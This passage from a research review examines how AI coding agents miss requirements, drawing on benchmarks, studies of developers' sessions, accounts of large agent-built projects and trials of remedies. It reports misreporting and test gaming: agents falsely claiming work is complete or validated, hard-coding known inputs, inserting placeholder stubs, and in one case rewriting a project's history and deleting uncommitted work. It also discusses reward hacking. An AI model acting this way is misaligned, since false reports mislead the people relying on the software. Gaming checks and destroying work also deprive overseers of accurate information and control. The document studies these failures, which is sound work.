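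Four of the nine concerned code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another case, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations working, although one round earlier the grader had given both practice cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

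The second example looks worse because the agent had received contrary evidence. Zeng, Liu and Lin found similar behaviour in Multi-step SWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. The model accepted the result because the previous release's code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left.

None of these cases proves that an agent intended to deceive. The studies compare statements with records, which does not establish whether the agent treated a statement as false and made it to mislead. A model may lose track of earlier feedback in a long session, or wrongly conclude that a later edit solved the problem. In one report, GPT-5.5 described improvements that the delivered program did not contain. The agent may have been describing its latest work accurately, since the evaluation system had selected an earlier version because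 it scored higher. In every case, a customer who relies on the report is misinformed about the delivered program.

### Why the agents' own tests miss unfinished work

Many false reports follow a successful test run. In Multi-step SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every test visible to the model. Only two of those tests covered floats, elements that text flows around. The hidden tests included 22 float tests, which exposed errors in how the program sized floats.

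An agent's own tests can make a program worse. Qwen 3.8 Max was building an email server, and its workspace contained the standard that defines the order of inputs for moving a message. The agent wrote a test with the order reversed, then changed its code to match the test.

In successful attempts at the same steps, the models usually checked the program against something independent. On a project to build secure network connections, Claude Opus 5.5 set up an established conformance test program and fixed the faults it found. Gemini 4 Argon tested its version against only one existing program, and its attempt failed. These are selected examples, so they do not show how much independent checks would help on average.

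The planted faults in *TestSuiteBench* measure this weakness more systematically. Each fault sits in its own copy of an application and breaks one requirement. The table sets each model's tests beside the programs it built from the same specifications:

| Model | Planted faults its tests caught | Its tests that were valid | Reference tests its own programs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
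| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

A slightly more thorough test would have caught some of the missed faults. One specification required a search command to accept several files, and the faulty copy ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol missed the fault because it tested the command with a single file, while Claude Opus 5 caught it by using two. In another application, the faulty copy produced a script for the wrong command-line program. Opus 5's test requested the right script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so it passed.

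Unclear specifications do not explain the low scores. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run a correct copy of the application, the share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol caught 31.3% of the faults at its low reasoning setting and 46.5% at "xhigh". Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference sets contained, while Opus 5 wrote about 9% fewer.

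Even with a catch rate of 55.5%, many faulty programs will look finished. Suppose a program breaks three requirements and the agent's tests have a 55.5% chance of catching each fault, independently of the others. The tests will catch all three only 17% of the time. In the other 83% of cases, the agent could fix everything its tests found, see every test pass, and submit a program with at least one requirement still broken.

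Real omissions may be easier to catch than these faults. The researchers deliberately made the faults narrow, and 73% of them were each caught by only one reference test. If a whole feature were missing, many tests would fail. On the other hand, the agents in TestSuiteBench only had to write tests, although some also built trial versions of the applications to help them. An agent whose main job is to build the program may put less effort into its tests, and may write none for a feature it accidentally left out.

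Mocks can hide a placeholder even if the agent does write a test that involves it. In this invented piece of the booking program, the storage component cannot load anything:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

class Storage:
    def load(self, day):
        pass

def rooms_in_use(storage, day):
    return {b["room"] for b in storage.load(day)}

def test_rooms_in_use():
    storage = Mock()
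    storage.load.return_value = [{"room": "Blue"}]
    assert rooms_in_use(storage, "Monday") == {"Blue"}
```

The test passes because it replaces the real storage with a stand-in that always returns one booking. With the real `Storage`, `load` returns nothing and `rooms_in_use` crashes. A test that saved a booking and loaded it again through the real `Storage` would have exposed the placeholder.

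Agents add mocks in a larger share of their test commits than other contributors do, but the difference is smaller when Hora and Robbes compare contributors within the same project. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the typical rates were 36% for agents and 28% for others. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, they were 27% and 24%, a negligible difference. Some of the overall gap probably comes from the kinds of project that use agents heavily.

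### Do rewards based on tests encourage placeholders?

Developers can train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. If the reward depends only on passing tests, a placeholder in an untested function does not lower it. Such rewards are therefore a possible cause of unfinished code.

A calculation shows that the incentive is less obvious than it seems. Let *q* be the chance that the tests exercise a given function, and *s* the chance that a genuine attempt at it is correct. Assume that everything else works and that a placeholder fails any test that exercises it.

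- A placeholder passes with probability 1 − *q*.
- A genuine attempt passes with probability 1 − *q* + *qs*.

If the tests exercise the function 10% of the time and half of all genuine attempts are correct, the placeholder passes 90% of the time and the genuine attempt 95%. Whatever the percentages, the genuine attempt never passes less often than the placeholder. Incomplete tests give the model little reason to finish the function, but the placeholder has an advantage only if there is another factor, such as a penalty for long answers or a risk that the new code will break another feature.

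But if a model can pass the tests without doing the general job, as Qwen3.6 did with its two practice cases, special code for known inputs can earn the full reward. That agent was responding to scores during a single session, however, so its behaviour is not evidence of what it learned in training. Neither is the behaviour of the SWE-Marathon agents that tried to pass the tests without doing the work. Zeng, Liu and Lin did show that an automatic grader can reward empty work. Before they strengthened their checks, code they had planted to look for weaknesses could pass one step just by reporting every test as passing.

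Rewards may contribute to false reports in a different way. Yang, He and colleagues discuss Tang and colleagues' suggestion that current rewards favour correct code and answers that sound complete, because the accuracy of a report is harder to measure. They cite a related case in which a model that simulated the results of an agent's actions learned to add assurances of success. Its scores from a language model judge rose, but its predictions did not become more accurate. This is evidence that training with such a judge can reward reassuring language. It doesn't show that rewards based on tests produce placeholders, or that they caused the false reports in SWE-chat.

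The GPT-4 Turbo episode doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI never identified the cause. Researchers could test it directly by training copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards: one based on a few tests, one on much more thorough tests, and one that also depended on the accuracy of the final report. They could then count the placeholders and false claims each copy produced on new tasks. Yang, He and colleagues propose part of this experiment, with feedback on individual claims in a report, and describe the link between rewards and false reports as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

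## Evidence from everyday use and large projects

Researchers chose the tasks in most of the experiments described so far. Developers who use coding agents on their own projects run into the same kinds of failure: missing features, later changes that undo requirements already met, and false claims that the work is finished. The frequency of these failures is much harder to measure outside experiments, because few real projects have a complete specification to check the software against.

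### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions that developers had made public, from 1,639 repositories. About 12,200 came from code editors with a built-in agent, such as Cursor, and 8,300 from command-line agents, such as Claude Code. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. Over a quarter come from SWE-chat, the collection that Yang, He and colleagues used to study agents' reports, so the two studies are not fully independent.

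The researchers looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed possible episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of them because the quotations did not support the complaint, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

GPT-5.4 then labelled what had gone wrong. An episode could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column compares each category with the definition of a requirement error used here:

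| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Is it a requirement error? |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Sometimes, but many constraints concern how the agent works |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Sometimes, but many of the requests were unclear |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | No, though the report may hide one |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Often, including many ordinary bugs |
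| Misdiagnosed a problem in the project | 11.6% | Not in itself |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Not usually |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | No |

The largest category mixes instructions about how the agent should work with instructions about what it should build. Some developers told the agent to mark tasks as done only after they had approved them. An agent that ignores this is annoying to work with, but its program may still meet every requirement. In another case, a developer wanted a small database change to let one column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure. Tang and colleagues do not count the two kinds separately.

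In 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer, the request had left out something important. One developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, and the developer then had to ask how to reach the next page. The request allowed either design, so the agent's choice was not a requirement error.

The study therefore has no count of missing features. The closest figure is for false reports that overlap with broken constraints, where the agent said it had met a condition but the log showed it had not. These make up 27.6% of the false reports, or about 1,000 episodes, which is 6% of the total.

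In one false report, a developer had asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the whole chain of functions was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got a database error because there was no column called `extra_ips`. This is an integration failure, since one part of the program relied on a column that the database lacked. GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause. The agent may never have written the code that creates the column, or nobody may have run that code on the developer's database. In either case, adding one address would have exposed the problem.

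### Causes and costs of the episodes

GPT-5.4 attributed 36.5% of the episodes to a failure to follow a clear instruction and 15.4% to an underspecified instruction. It attributed another 11.1% to acting before looking at enough of the project and 4.3% to losing track of earlier context. It could not find a cause for 26.9%.

These are among the study's least reliable results. The causes the model assigned matched the experts' agreed answers 72% of the time, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other only 65% of the time. "Failure to follow an instruction" is also a catch-all category for cases where no more specific cause fits, so it does not explain why the agent ignored the instruction.

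In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these 11, an agent rewrote a project's saved history and deleted work that the developer had not yet committed.

Only 9.3% of episodes have logs that show how the problem ended. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. The 3.0% figure is not evidence that agents rarely correct themselves, because the study included an episode only if the developer objected or corrected the agent. Most mistakes that an agent fixed on its own would therefore be missing.

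The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of that decline may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, which had 5 episodes per 100 messages, compared with 13 in editors. Broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, but they did not necessarily become more frequent. The rise in the share of false reports was not statistically significant when command-line sessions and editors were analyzed separately.

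Developers who record and publish their sessions are probably not typical, and the study includes little private company code. It also does not capture any omission that the developer overlooked or fixed without comment. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 44% of the code that agents wrote in SWE-chat sessions remained in the final commits. Developers may therefore replace a lot of code without telling the agent what was wrong with it.

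### Incomplete features in commits, conversations and interviews

For *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for commit messages from January 2022 to October 2025 in which developers blamed an AI tool for a fault, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", and confirmed 230 commits by hand. They read 299 ChatGPT conversations that contained an apology or similar admission, and found real coding mistakes in 453 exchanges. They also interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

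They sorted the problems into 87 types. These are the groups most relevant to requirement errors, with the number of cases from each source:

| Group | Commits | Conversations | Interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and interfaces that do not resolve | 19 | 67 | 7 | 93 |
| Syntax and type errors | 36 | 42 | 8 | 86 |
| Faulty data handling | 26 | 47 | 4 | 77 |
| Wrong use of existing functions | 24 | 40 | 9 | 73 |
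| Unsuitable algorithm | 7 | 54 | 10 | 71 |
| Faulty logic | 27 | 30 | 8 | 65 |
| Incomplete features | 10 | 29 | 10 | 49 |

(The paper's text gives some totals as one higher, including 50 incomplete features.)

The incomplete features were 44 partial implementations and 5 accidental deletions. There were almost twice as many problems with names and interfaces (93), of which 68 were references to functions or attributes that do not exist. Many of these involve outside libraries, so the figure of 93 should not be used as a count of failures to connect a program's own components.

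The method probably undercounts missing features. The search matched a commit only if its message mentioned a fix, a problem and an AI tool to blame. A developer adding a weekly report that the AI had left out would more likely write "add weekly report", which the search would miss. The study also excluded conversations of more than 19 exchanges, which contain the most requirements for a model to miss. When the researchers checked 30 of these longer conversations, they found 128 further problems. All of them fit the existing types, but the proportions may differ.

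In the interviews, 16 of the 20 participants confirmed that AI tools omit requested features when there is too much context to handle, although the paper reports elsewhere that half of the participants had experienced incomplete features. These answers are consistent with the table, because a problem can affect most users and still be a small share of all their problems. Many participants had responded by breaking large tasks into small steps that they could review.

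A later request can undo a requirement that the program already met. In one conversation, a developer working in the language F# asked ChatGPT to add a `Yield` method that would set all values to reasonable defaults, and the model did so. The developer then asked it to extend the code to more types of data. The new version handled those types but no longer had any of the `Yield` methods.

In the similar Cleo case from BOBA, the benchmark had hidden the earlier request from the agent. The F# developer had made both requests in the same conversation, so this failure can also occur when the earlier request is not hidden.

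The researchers could identify a cause for 186 problems. The most common was incomplete requirements in the prompt (43), followed by the model losing track in a long conversation (28), inventing functions (27) and ignoring instructions (24). Incomplete, ambiguous or wrong instructions from the user caused 70 of the problems (38%).

### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Accounts of large projects by the people who ran them can show how much of a specification the agents eventually met and what help they had. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes one such project from February 2026. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini wanted one written from scratch in Rust without outside code. It had to be compatible with GCC, a standard compiler, optimise the programs it produced, and compile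 the Linux operating system's kernel. The specification set some aspects of the internal design but gave no detail on how to build them.

Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel with no agent in charge, wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks for just under $20,000. It could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites that Carlini tried.

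The new compiler still did not meet the specification in several places. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took up more than 60, so it called GCC for this part. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, and the demonstration used GCC's instead. Even with every optimisation on, the new compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with every optimisation off.

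The agents had not overlooked these requirements. Carlini tried hard to get several of the problems fixed but did not fully succeed, so these gaps probably reflect the limits of the model's ability. In E2EDevBench, by contrast, few of the unmet requirements seem to have been too hard for the model.

Most of Carlini's own effort went into tests and feedback. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that made it harder for changes to damage existing code. The agents also got stuck on the kernel because all 16 kept finding and fixing the same bug. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that each agent could look for faults in different files. This worked only because a correct compiler already existed.

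Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, was fairly impressed with the result. In a review that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Lattner compared it to a competent textbook implementation of the kind a strong team of undergraduates might build.

### The Bun rewrite

A larger project followed in May 2026 with the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July by Bun's creator, describes the work. Up to 64 agents using an early version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of code, which took 11 days and cost about $165,000. The agents had no written specification of Bun's features. The old code defined what the new code had to do, and the existing test suite made more than a million checks.

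Early on, when Sumner told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they substituted placeholder stubs for functions that had errors and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

Sumner merged the new code after every test had passed on all platforms. It turned out to contain 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. All have since been fixed by the team. One came from a leftover placeholder:

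```rust
pub const BSS_OVERFLOW_BLOCK_SIZE: usize = 64;
```

A comment above this line marked the number as a placeholder until a later phase of the work. The original value was 2,048. The placeholder reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The test suite did not catch the problem.

Another regression was an integration failure. The old code added a file to a list that Bun uses to refresh web pages during development, and checked the result in the same line. The agents put the translated line inside `debug_assert!`, which Rust removes from release builds. The function for adding files still existed, but only debug builds called it.

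Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents, reading their output and changing their instructions. Two reviewing agents examined each change without seeing the reasoning behind it. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running.

### Building from documentation

The Bun agents could copy the behaviour of existing code line by line. A project by Cursor, the maker of the code editor, comes closer to building from a specification. In 2026, its agents rebuilt the database program SQLite in Rust using only the documentation. Cursor evaluated the result with SQL tests that it had withheld from the agents. A new system for organising the agents reached 80% on these tests in four hours using Grok 4.5. Cursor's older system, with the same models and time budget, got out of control, and the company had to pause it within two hours.

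The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that every configuration of the new system scored 100% on the test suite, while the older one got bogged down in conflicting changes. Both systems used the same models, so the large difference must have come from how the agents worked together. But the tests consisted of database queries, which would probably not show, for example, whether the program recovers properly after a power cut. Cursor also says that an earlier web browser its agents had built "fell far short of polished software".

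Two Rust versions of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, appeared in the autumn of 2026. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), argues that agents could write them because curl's code, documentation and thousands of tests already formed a "perfect specification". The curl project fixed more than 200 bugs during the roughly three weeks that one of the rewrites took, and neither rewrite includes those fixes. Stenberg has defended curl's use of C for years and had no contact with the people behind the rewrites, so his argument is an informed outsider's opinion. Still, most customers who want new software have no such specification.

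People still need to read the code even when the tests are good. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes passed the specification's tests with a shortcut that worked only for the case being tested. The maintainer needed comparisons with the older version and human review to guide the work. Ryan Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI product with no hand-written code, where people directed the work and agents carried it out.

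People choose which of their projects to write about, and several of these authors work for companies that sell the tools. Anthropic, for example, reports that its developers migrated ten code packages in a month, but its article covers only two of them. These accounts show that agents can complete very large projects under close supervision, but not how many similar attempts failed.

### Where everyday use and the benchmarks disagree

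In both the benchmarks and the records of everyday use, models often break things that already worked, as in BOBA, the F# conversation and the compiler project. They also often report work as complete when it is not.

The studies differ on how many of the problems are omissions. Absent features made up about a third of the unmet requirements in E2EDevBench, while incomplete features made up about 6% of the problems that Tufano and colleagues recorded. Much of this difference probably comes from how people work and how researchers count. A developer who asks ChatGPT for one function at a time gives it few features to omit. If the model cannot run the code, every invented function name reaches the developer, whereas an agent would usually detect the error and fix it. The E2EDevBench graders also checked a list of every requirement, which few developers do.

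The findings on causes also seem to conflict. Missing information had a very large effect in SWE-Clar, but Tang and colleagues blamed ignored instructions more than twice as often as underspecified ones. Their method may explain this, because it counts only episodes in which a developer objects. A developer who notices a gap in the original request can ask for the missing feature without objecting.

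A missing feature also does less harm when a developer is there to notice it and ask again, which can't happen in a benchmark that counts the program as a failure. This helps less as agents work more independently. Of the episodes that caused damage, 31% of those in command-line sessions affected the wider project, for example by publishing the wrong page or committing to the wrong branch, compared with 13% of those in editors.

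The large projects are limited evidence that benchmarks underestimate agents. Carlini's compiler is more than 13 times as long as the median program in E2E-SWE, but its agents had a working compiler to compare theirs with and a person who kept improving the tests. An all-or-nothing benchmark would still have failed it. The Bun rewrite passed every test, so such a benchmark would have counted it as complete, but it still had 19 regressions. The median E2E-SWE program is far smaller but has only 38 hidden tests, so some programs that pass all their tests probably have undiscovered faults too.

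## Trials of methods to prevent missing requirements

In the compiler and Bun projects, people kept changing how the agents worked until the results improved, but they changed many things at once. A controlled trial changes one step and measures the difference. If adding a check for unimplemented requirements reduces the number of missing features, then failing to notice the gaps was part of the cause. But remedies usually also give the model extra computation, and an agent without the remedy might have done as well with the same amount.

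### How TraceDev finds missing requirements

In *TraceDev*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that records how requirements, design and code connect, and repairs the gaps it finds. Its input is a *use case*, a structured description of one task a user performs. A use case lists who takes part, what must be true beforehand, the steps, and what must be true at the end. One use case, for editing records of cultural sites, requires the agency to have logged in. When the researchers gave it to ChatDev, ChatDev wrote a program that followed the main steps but left out the login condition.

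TraceDev divides the work among five agents:

1. The refiner puts the use case into a standard form and adds missing subjects, so that "Check that…" becomes "The system checks that…".
2. The designer draws a class diagram and a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which components call each other.
3. The developer writes code from these diagrams.
4. The tester writes and runs tests, and returns failures to the developer up to five times.
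5. The validator looks for requirements that have no matching design or code, and requests up to three rounds of repairs.

The validator builds a graph whose nodes are the parts of the use case, the parts of the design and the code files. A language model links each requirement to the design element that represents it, if there is one. A parser then searches the code for a definition or call that matches each design element. The validator reports requirements with no design element to the designer, and design elements with no matching code to the developer.

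### One requirement from sentence to test

The booking program needs a weekly report of the hours booked in each room. Suppose the designer and then the developer overlook it:

| Stage | What exists | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refined sentence | "The system adds up the hours booked in each room" | One requirement |
| First design | Storage, booking rules and web page | No link to the design, so the designer must revise |
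| Second design | A new class, `WeeklyReport`, with a method called `hours` | The requirement has a design |
| First code | No `WeeklyReport` | No link to the code, so the developer must revise |
| Second code | `report.py` defines `WeeklyReport.hours` | Every link exists |

The links would be complete even if `hours` contained only `pass`, because the parser looks for a matching name and does not check that the code works. The program therefore still needs a test that begins with a user's booking:

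```python
def test_weekly_report():
    book("Blue", "Monday", 9, 10)
    assert show_weekly_report() == {"Blue": 1}
```

This test fails if `hours` is empty, if the report page never uses it, or if `book` never saves the booking. TraceDev's tester might write such a test, but the graph does not include tests, so it cannot show which requirements lack one.

### What TraceDev's results show

The researchers used 125 use cases from a tourism system and a school system. A language model wrote 2,141 test cases from the use cases and the original code, and the researchers kept only tests that the original code passed. Another model judged whether each tested behaviour was present in the new program. These are the results for the tourism system:

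| System | Behaviour present, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tests passed, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Behaviour present, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tests passed, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tokens per use case, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 41.0% | 18.7% | 37.0% | 20.0% | 276,610 |
| ChatDev | 47.3% | 23.4% | 41.6% | 16.5% | 71,456 |
| TraceDev | 71.7% | 53.6% | 54.8% | 47.2% | 47,234 |

The school system gave similar results. With Gemini, TraceDev used slightly more tokens than ChatDev on the tourism system and took about 75% longer.

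The researchers then removed one agent at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.2 on the tourism system. The validator did most to restore missing behaviour. Without it, the share of behaviour present fell from 54.8% to 39.9%, slightly below ChatDev's. The tester did most to make the code work. When it was removed, the share of tests passed fell from 47.2% to 13.9%, although the amount of code hardly changed.

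This is good evidence that unnoticed gaps cause omissions, but removing the validator also removes up to three rounds of revision. To measure how much the links themselves help, the researchers would need to test a version that revises its work three times without them.

Removing the designer cut the average program from 416 lines to 197. In E2EDevBench, by contrast, adding a designer made the results much worse. TraceDev checks the design against the requirements, which may prevent some of that harm, but its tasks are also much smaller.

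The two competing systems are weak baselines. In E2EDev, Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better with a plain prompt than with MetaGPT, so a system can beat MetaGPT by a wide margin and still do worse than a single agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged its own programs. Some tests may check details of the original code that are missing from the use case.

### Planning the whole repository first

A *repository planning graph* is a plan that connects a program's features to its files, functions and data. *RPG* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ZeroRepo, a system built around such a graph. ZeroRepo first chooses features using a catalogue of 1.5 million software capabilities. It then assigns the features to files, decides what data the parts will exchange, and defines each function's interface. Finally, it writes the code, starting with the parts that others depend on, and tests each function before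 adding it.

In one trial, ZeroRepo and several other systems generated versions of six well-known Python projects from general descriptions. ZeroRepo with o3-mini covered 81.5% of the feature categories in the original documentation and passed 69.7% of the tests. The strongest competitor, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, covered 54.2% of the categories and passed 33.9% of the tests.

ZeroRepo did not need the catalogue to cover most of the categories. On the machine-learning project, it covered 87.2% without the catalogue and 95.7% with it after 30 rounds of planning, while Claude Code covered 59.6%. After 40 rounds without the catalogue, ZeroRepo covered 97.9%.

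Coverage is a lenient measure, because one matching feature is enough to cover a whole category. A general description may also omit some categories, so a program that lacks them does not necessarily contain a requirement error. The systems' budgets were also unequal. Every system had 30 rounds, but ZeroRepo used its 30 only to choose features and could then make up to eight attempts to debug each function.

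Chen, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Repo0*, ran a fairer comparison, in which every planning method fed into the same process for writing, testing and repairing code. Their own method, Repo0, links a graph of requirements to a graph of components and revises the components before coding begins. It decides which ones to split by measuring *cohesion*, the share of a component's requirements that are related to each other:

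cohesion = related pairs of requirements / all possible pairs

Suppose one component of the booking program handles the overlap rule, the two-hour limit, the daily page and the weekly report. These four requirements make six pairs. If only two of the pairs are related, the component's cohesion is 2/6, or about 0.33. In Repo0, a component is a candidate for splitting if its cohesion is below 0.67 and it serves enough requirements. Components that serve mostly the same requirements are candidates for merging.

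The table gives results for three of the projects with GPT-5 mini. The plain agent is mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent.

| Original project | Coverage: plain agent | Coverage: planning graph | Coverage: Repo0 | Tests passed: plain agent | Tests passed: planning graph | Tests passed: Repo0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests (web requests) | 68.2% | 90.9% | 100% | 4.1% | 31.5% | 51.0% |
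| Statsmodels (statistics) | 18.2% | 70.4% | 80.7% | 0% | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| Django (websites) | 47.9% | 60.4% | 80.5% | 37.0% | 47.3% | 74.4% |

Planning therefore helped even when the coding process was the same. The researchers also removed parts of Repo0 one at a time. When the model was no longer given related requirements while writing a component, coverage fell by 4.6 points on Requests, 12.8 on Statsmodels and 9.2 on Django. On the last two, this was the largest loss from any single change. This result suggests that models omit features partly because they write each component with too little of the specification available.

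By contrast, writing components out of dependency order did not change coverage on Statsmodels, but it lowered the share of tests passed by 30 points. The features were present but worked less often. These estimates are somewhat uncertain. For example, the paper gives Repo0's coverage on Django as 80.5% in one table and 87.5% in another.

With DeepSeek V3.2, generating one of these programs with Repo0 cost between $12 and $28. The planning graph cost $9 more on one project, $36 more on another and $9 less on the third.

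### Reusing components that already work

A model can reuse existing components instead of writing every one from scratch. *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of 1,424 working components, each with its own interface, list of dependencies and tests. The paper's system, LEGO, breaks a request into capabilities and retrieves two candidate components for each. A language model adapts the useful ones to the new program and passes any interface change on to connected components. LEGO then runs the program and revises the parts that seem to have caused failures.

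The researchers tested it on 522 Python packages. They removed each package's code but kept its public interface and tests, which served as both the specification and the grading. The score measures how much of the original behaviour returned:

score = (tests passed by the new code − tests passed by an empty package) / (tests passed by the original − tests passed by an empty package)

If the original passes 100 tests, an empty package passes 10 and the new code passes 55, the score is 0.5. With GPT-5.6 Terra, LEGO averaged 0.513, compared with 0.318 for the same model when it could only run and revise its code. The share of packages that scored zero fell from 41.0% to 18.8%.

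Much of the gain came from adapting the components. Letting the model read existing files added only 0.006 to the score. When the system imported library components unchanged, the average score was slightly lower than without the library, and on the largest packages it fell from 0.135 to 0.060. The components therefore had to fit the rest of the program as well as work, which is good evidence that mismatched connections cause some of the failures.

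Some of the library's components came from the repositories the models had to rebuild. Excluding a package's own repository lowered LEGO's score from 0.513 to 0.474. A separate library with no overlap still raised the score by 0.135 over running and revising alone, so access to the original code explains only part of the benefit.

### Spending the same money on more attempts

Jin and colleagues also compared LEGO with an ordinary agent at nearly the same cost:

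| Method with GPT-5.6 Terra | Score | Cost per package |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.217 | $0.86 |
| Up to five attempts per module, with test results | 0.318 | $1.55 |
| Up to eight attempts per module, with test results | 0.344 | $2.07 |
| LEGO | 0.513 | $2.08 |

Going from one attempt to five raised the score by 0.101, but three more added only 0.026. Extra computation alone therefore does not explain LEGO's advantage, although the comparison leaves out the computation used to build the library.

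These attempts revised the same program. Another approach is to build several programs independently and choose the best. If each of three programs has a 60% chance of being complete, the chance that at least one is complete is 1 − 0.4<sup>3</sup>, or about 94%. A customer who chooses among them at random still has only a 60% chance of getting a complete program.

The benefit of making three attempts depends on how well the tests distinguish complete programs from incomplete ones. Suppose each incomplete program has one fault, and the tests catch 55.5% of such faults, as Claude Opus 5's tests did in *TestSuiteBench*. If the customer chooses at random among the programs that pass, the chance of getting a complete one is about 76%. This assumes that the tests never reject a complete program and that the three attempts are independent. Attempts by the same model may share mistakes, so the real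 benefit would probably be smaller.

A controlled trial would compare one agent that has three times the usual budget with three separate agents whose programs go through automatic selection. Hidden tests would measure both results.

### A separate agent that checks each requirement

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tested whether an agent catches more faults in a program it did not write. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each of three small services, including one for room booking, five times from a specification with ten requirements. The model then wrote tests, and separate checkers wrote others in new conversations. The researchers ran all the tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

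| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught | Extra tokens per service |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | None |
| Separate checker, using the specification only | 90.6% | 67,400 |
| Separate checker, using the specification and code | 93.7% | 76,400 |
| Separate checker, using the specification first and the code later | 95.4% | 125,900 |
| GPT-5.5 as checker, in the same two stages | 85.1% | 69,800 |

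The two-stage checker caught 11 of the faults more often than the builder did and one less often, and the two caught the other 34 equally often. If the checker made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. Most of the improvement came from the booking service and a documents service. On the third service, for equipment loans, both caught the same 14 of 15 faults every time.

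The builder's own programs passed every hidden test, so the trial measured how well the checkers caught planted faults and could not show whether the checkers prevent missing requirements. The checkers also used more tokens. Sion and April did not let the builder use the same number of tokens on additional tests, so the gain could come from the extra work as well as from the fresh conversation.

The two-stage checker's tests raised false alarms, rejecting a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. A fault in the researchers' test runner caused many of these rejections, but eight remained after they fixed it.

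### Do checkers help less as models improve?

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system with three agents. A planner turns a short request into a specification, a builder writes the program, and an evaluator uses the program in a browser. The first version ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Before each stage, the builder and evaluator agreed on what the finished work had to do. The stage for a game's level editor had 27 criteria.

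In one comparison, a single agent and the full system each received a one-sentence request for a program for making video games. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared but did not respond to the controls, because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. The full system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. It also planned many more features, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the evaluator.

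The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment. Early versions sometimes found real faults and approved the work anyway. Later, on a music program built with Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator reported that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. It also found that users could not drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required this.

With Opus 4.6, the developers could remove the division into stages and use the evaluator only at the end. They found that the evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but still helped with harder ones. This is an informal observation from the company that makes the model, but it is consistent with the results on the three small services, where Sonnet 5.5 met every requirement and a checker had none to restore.

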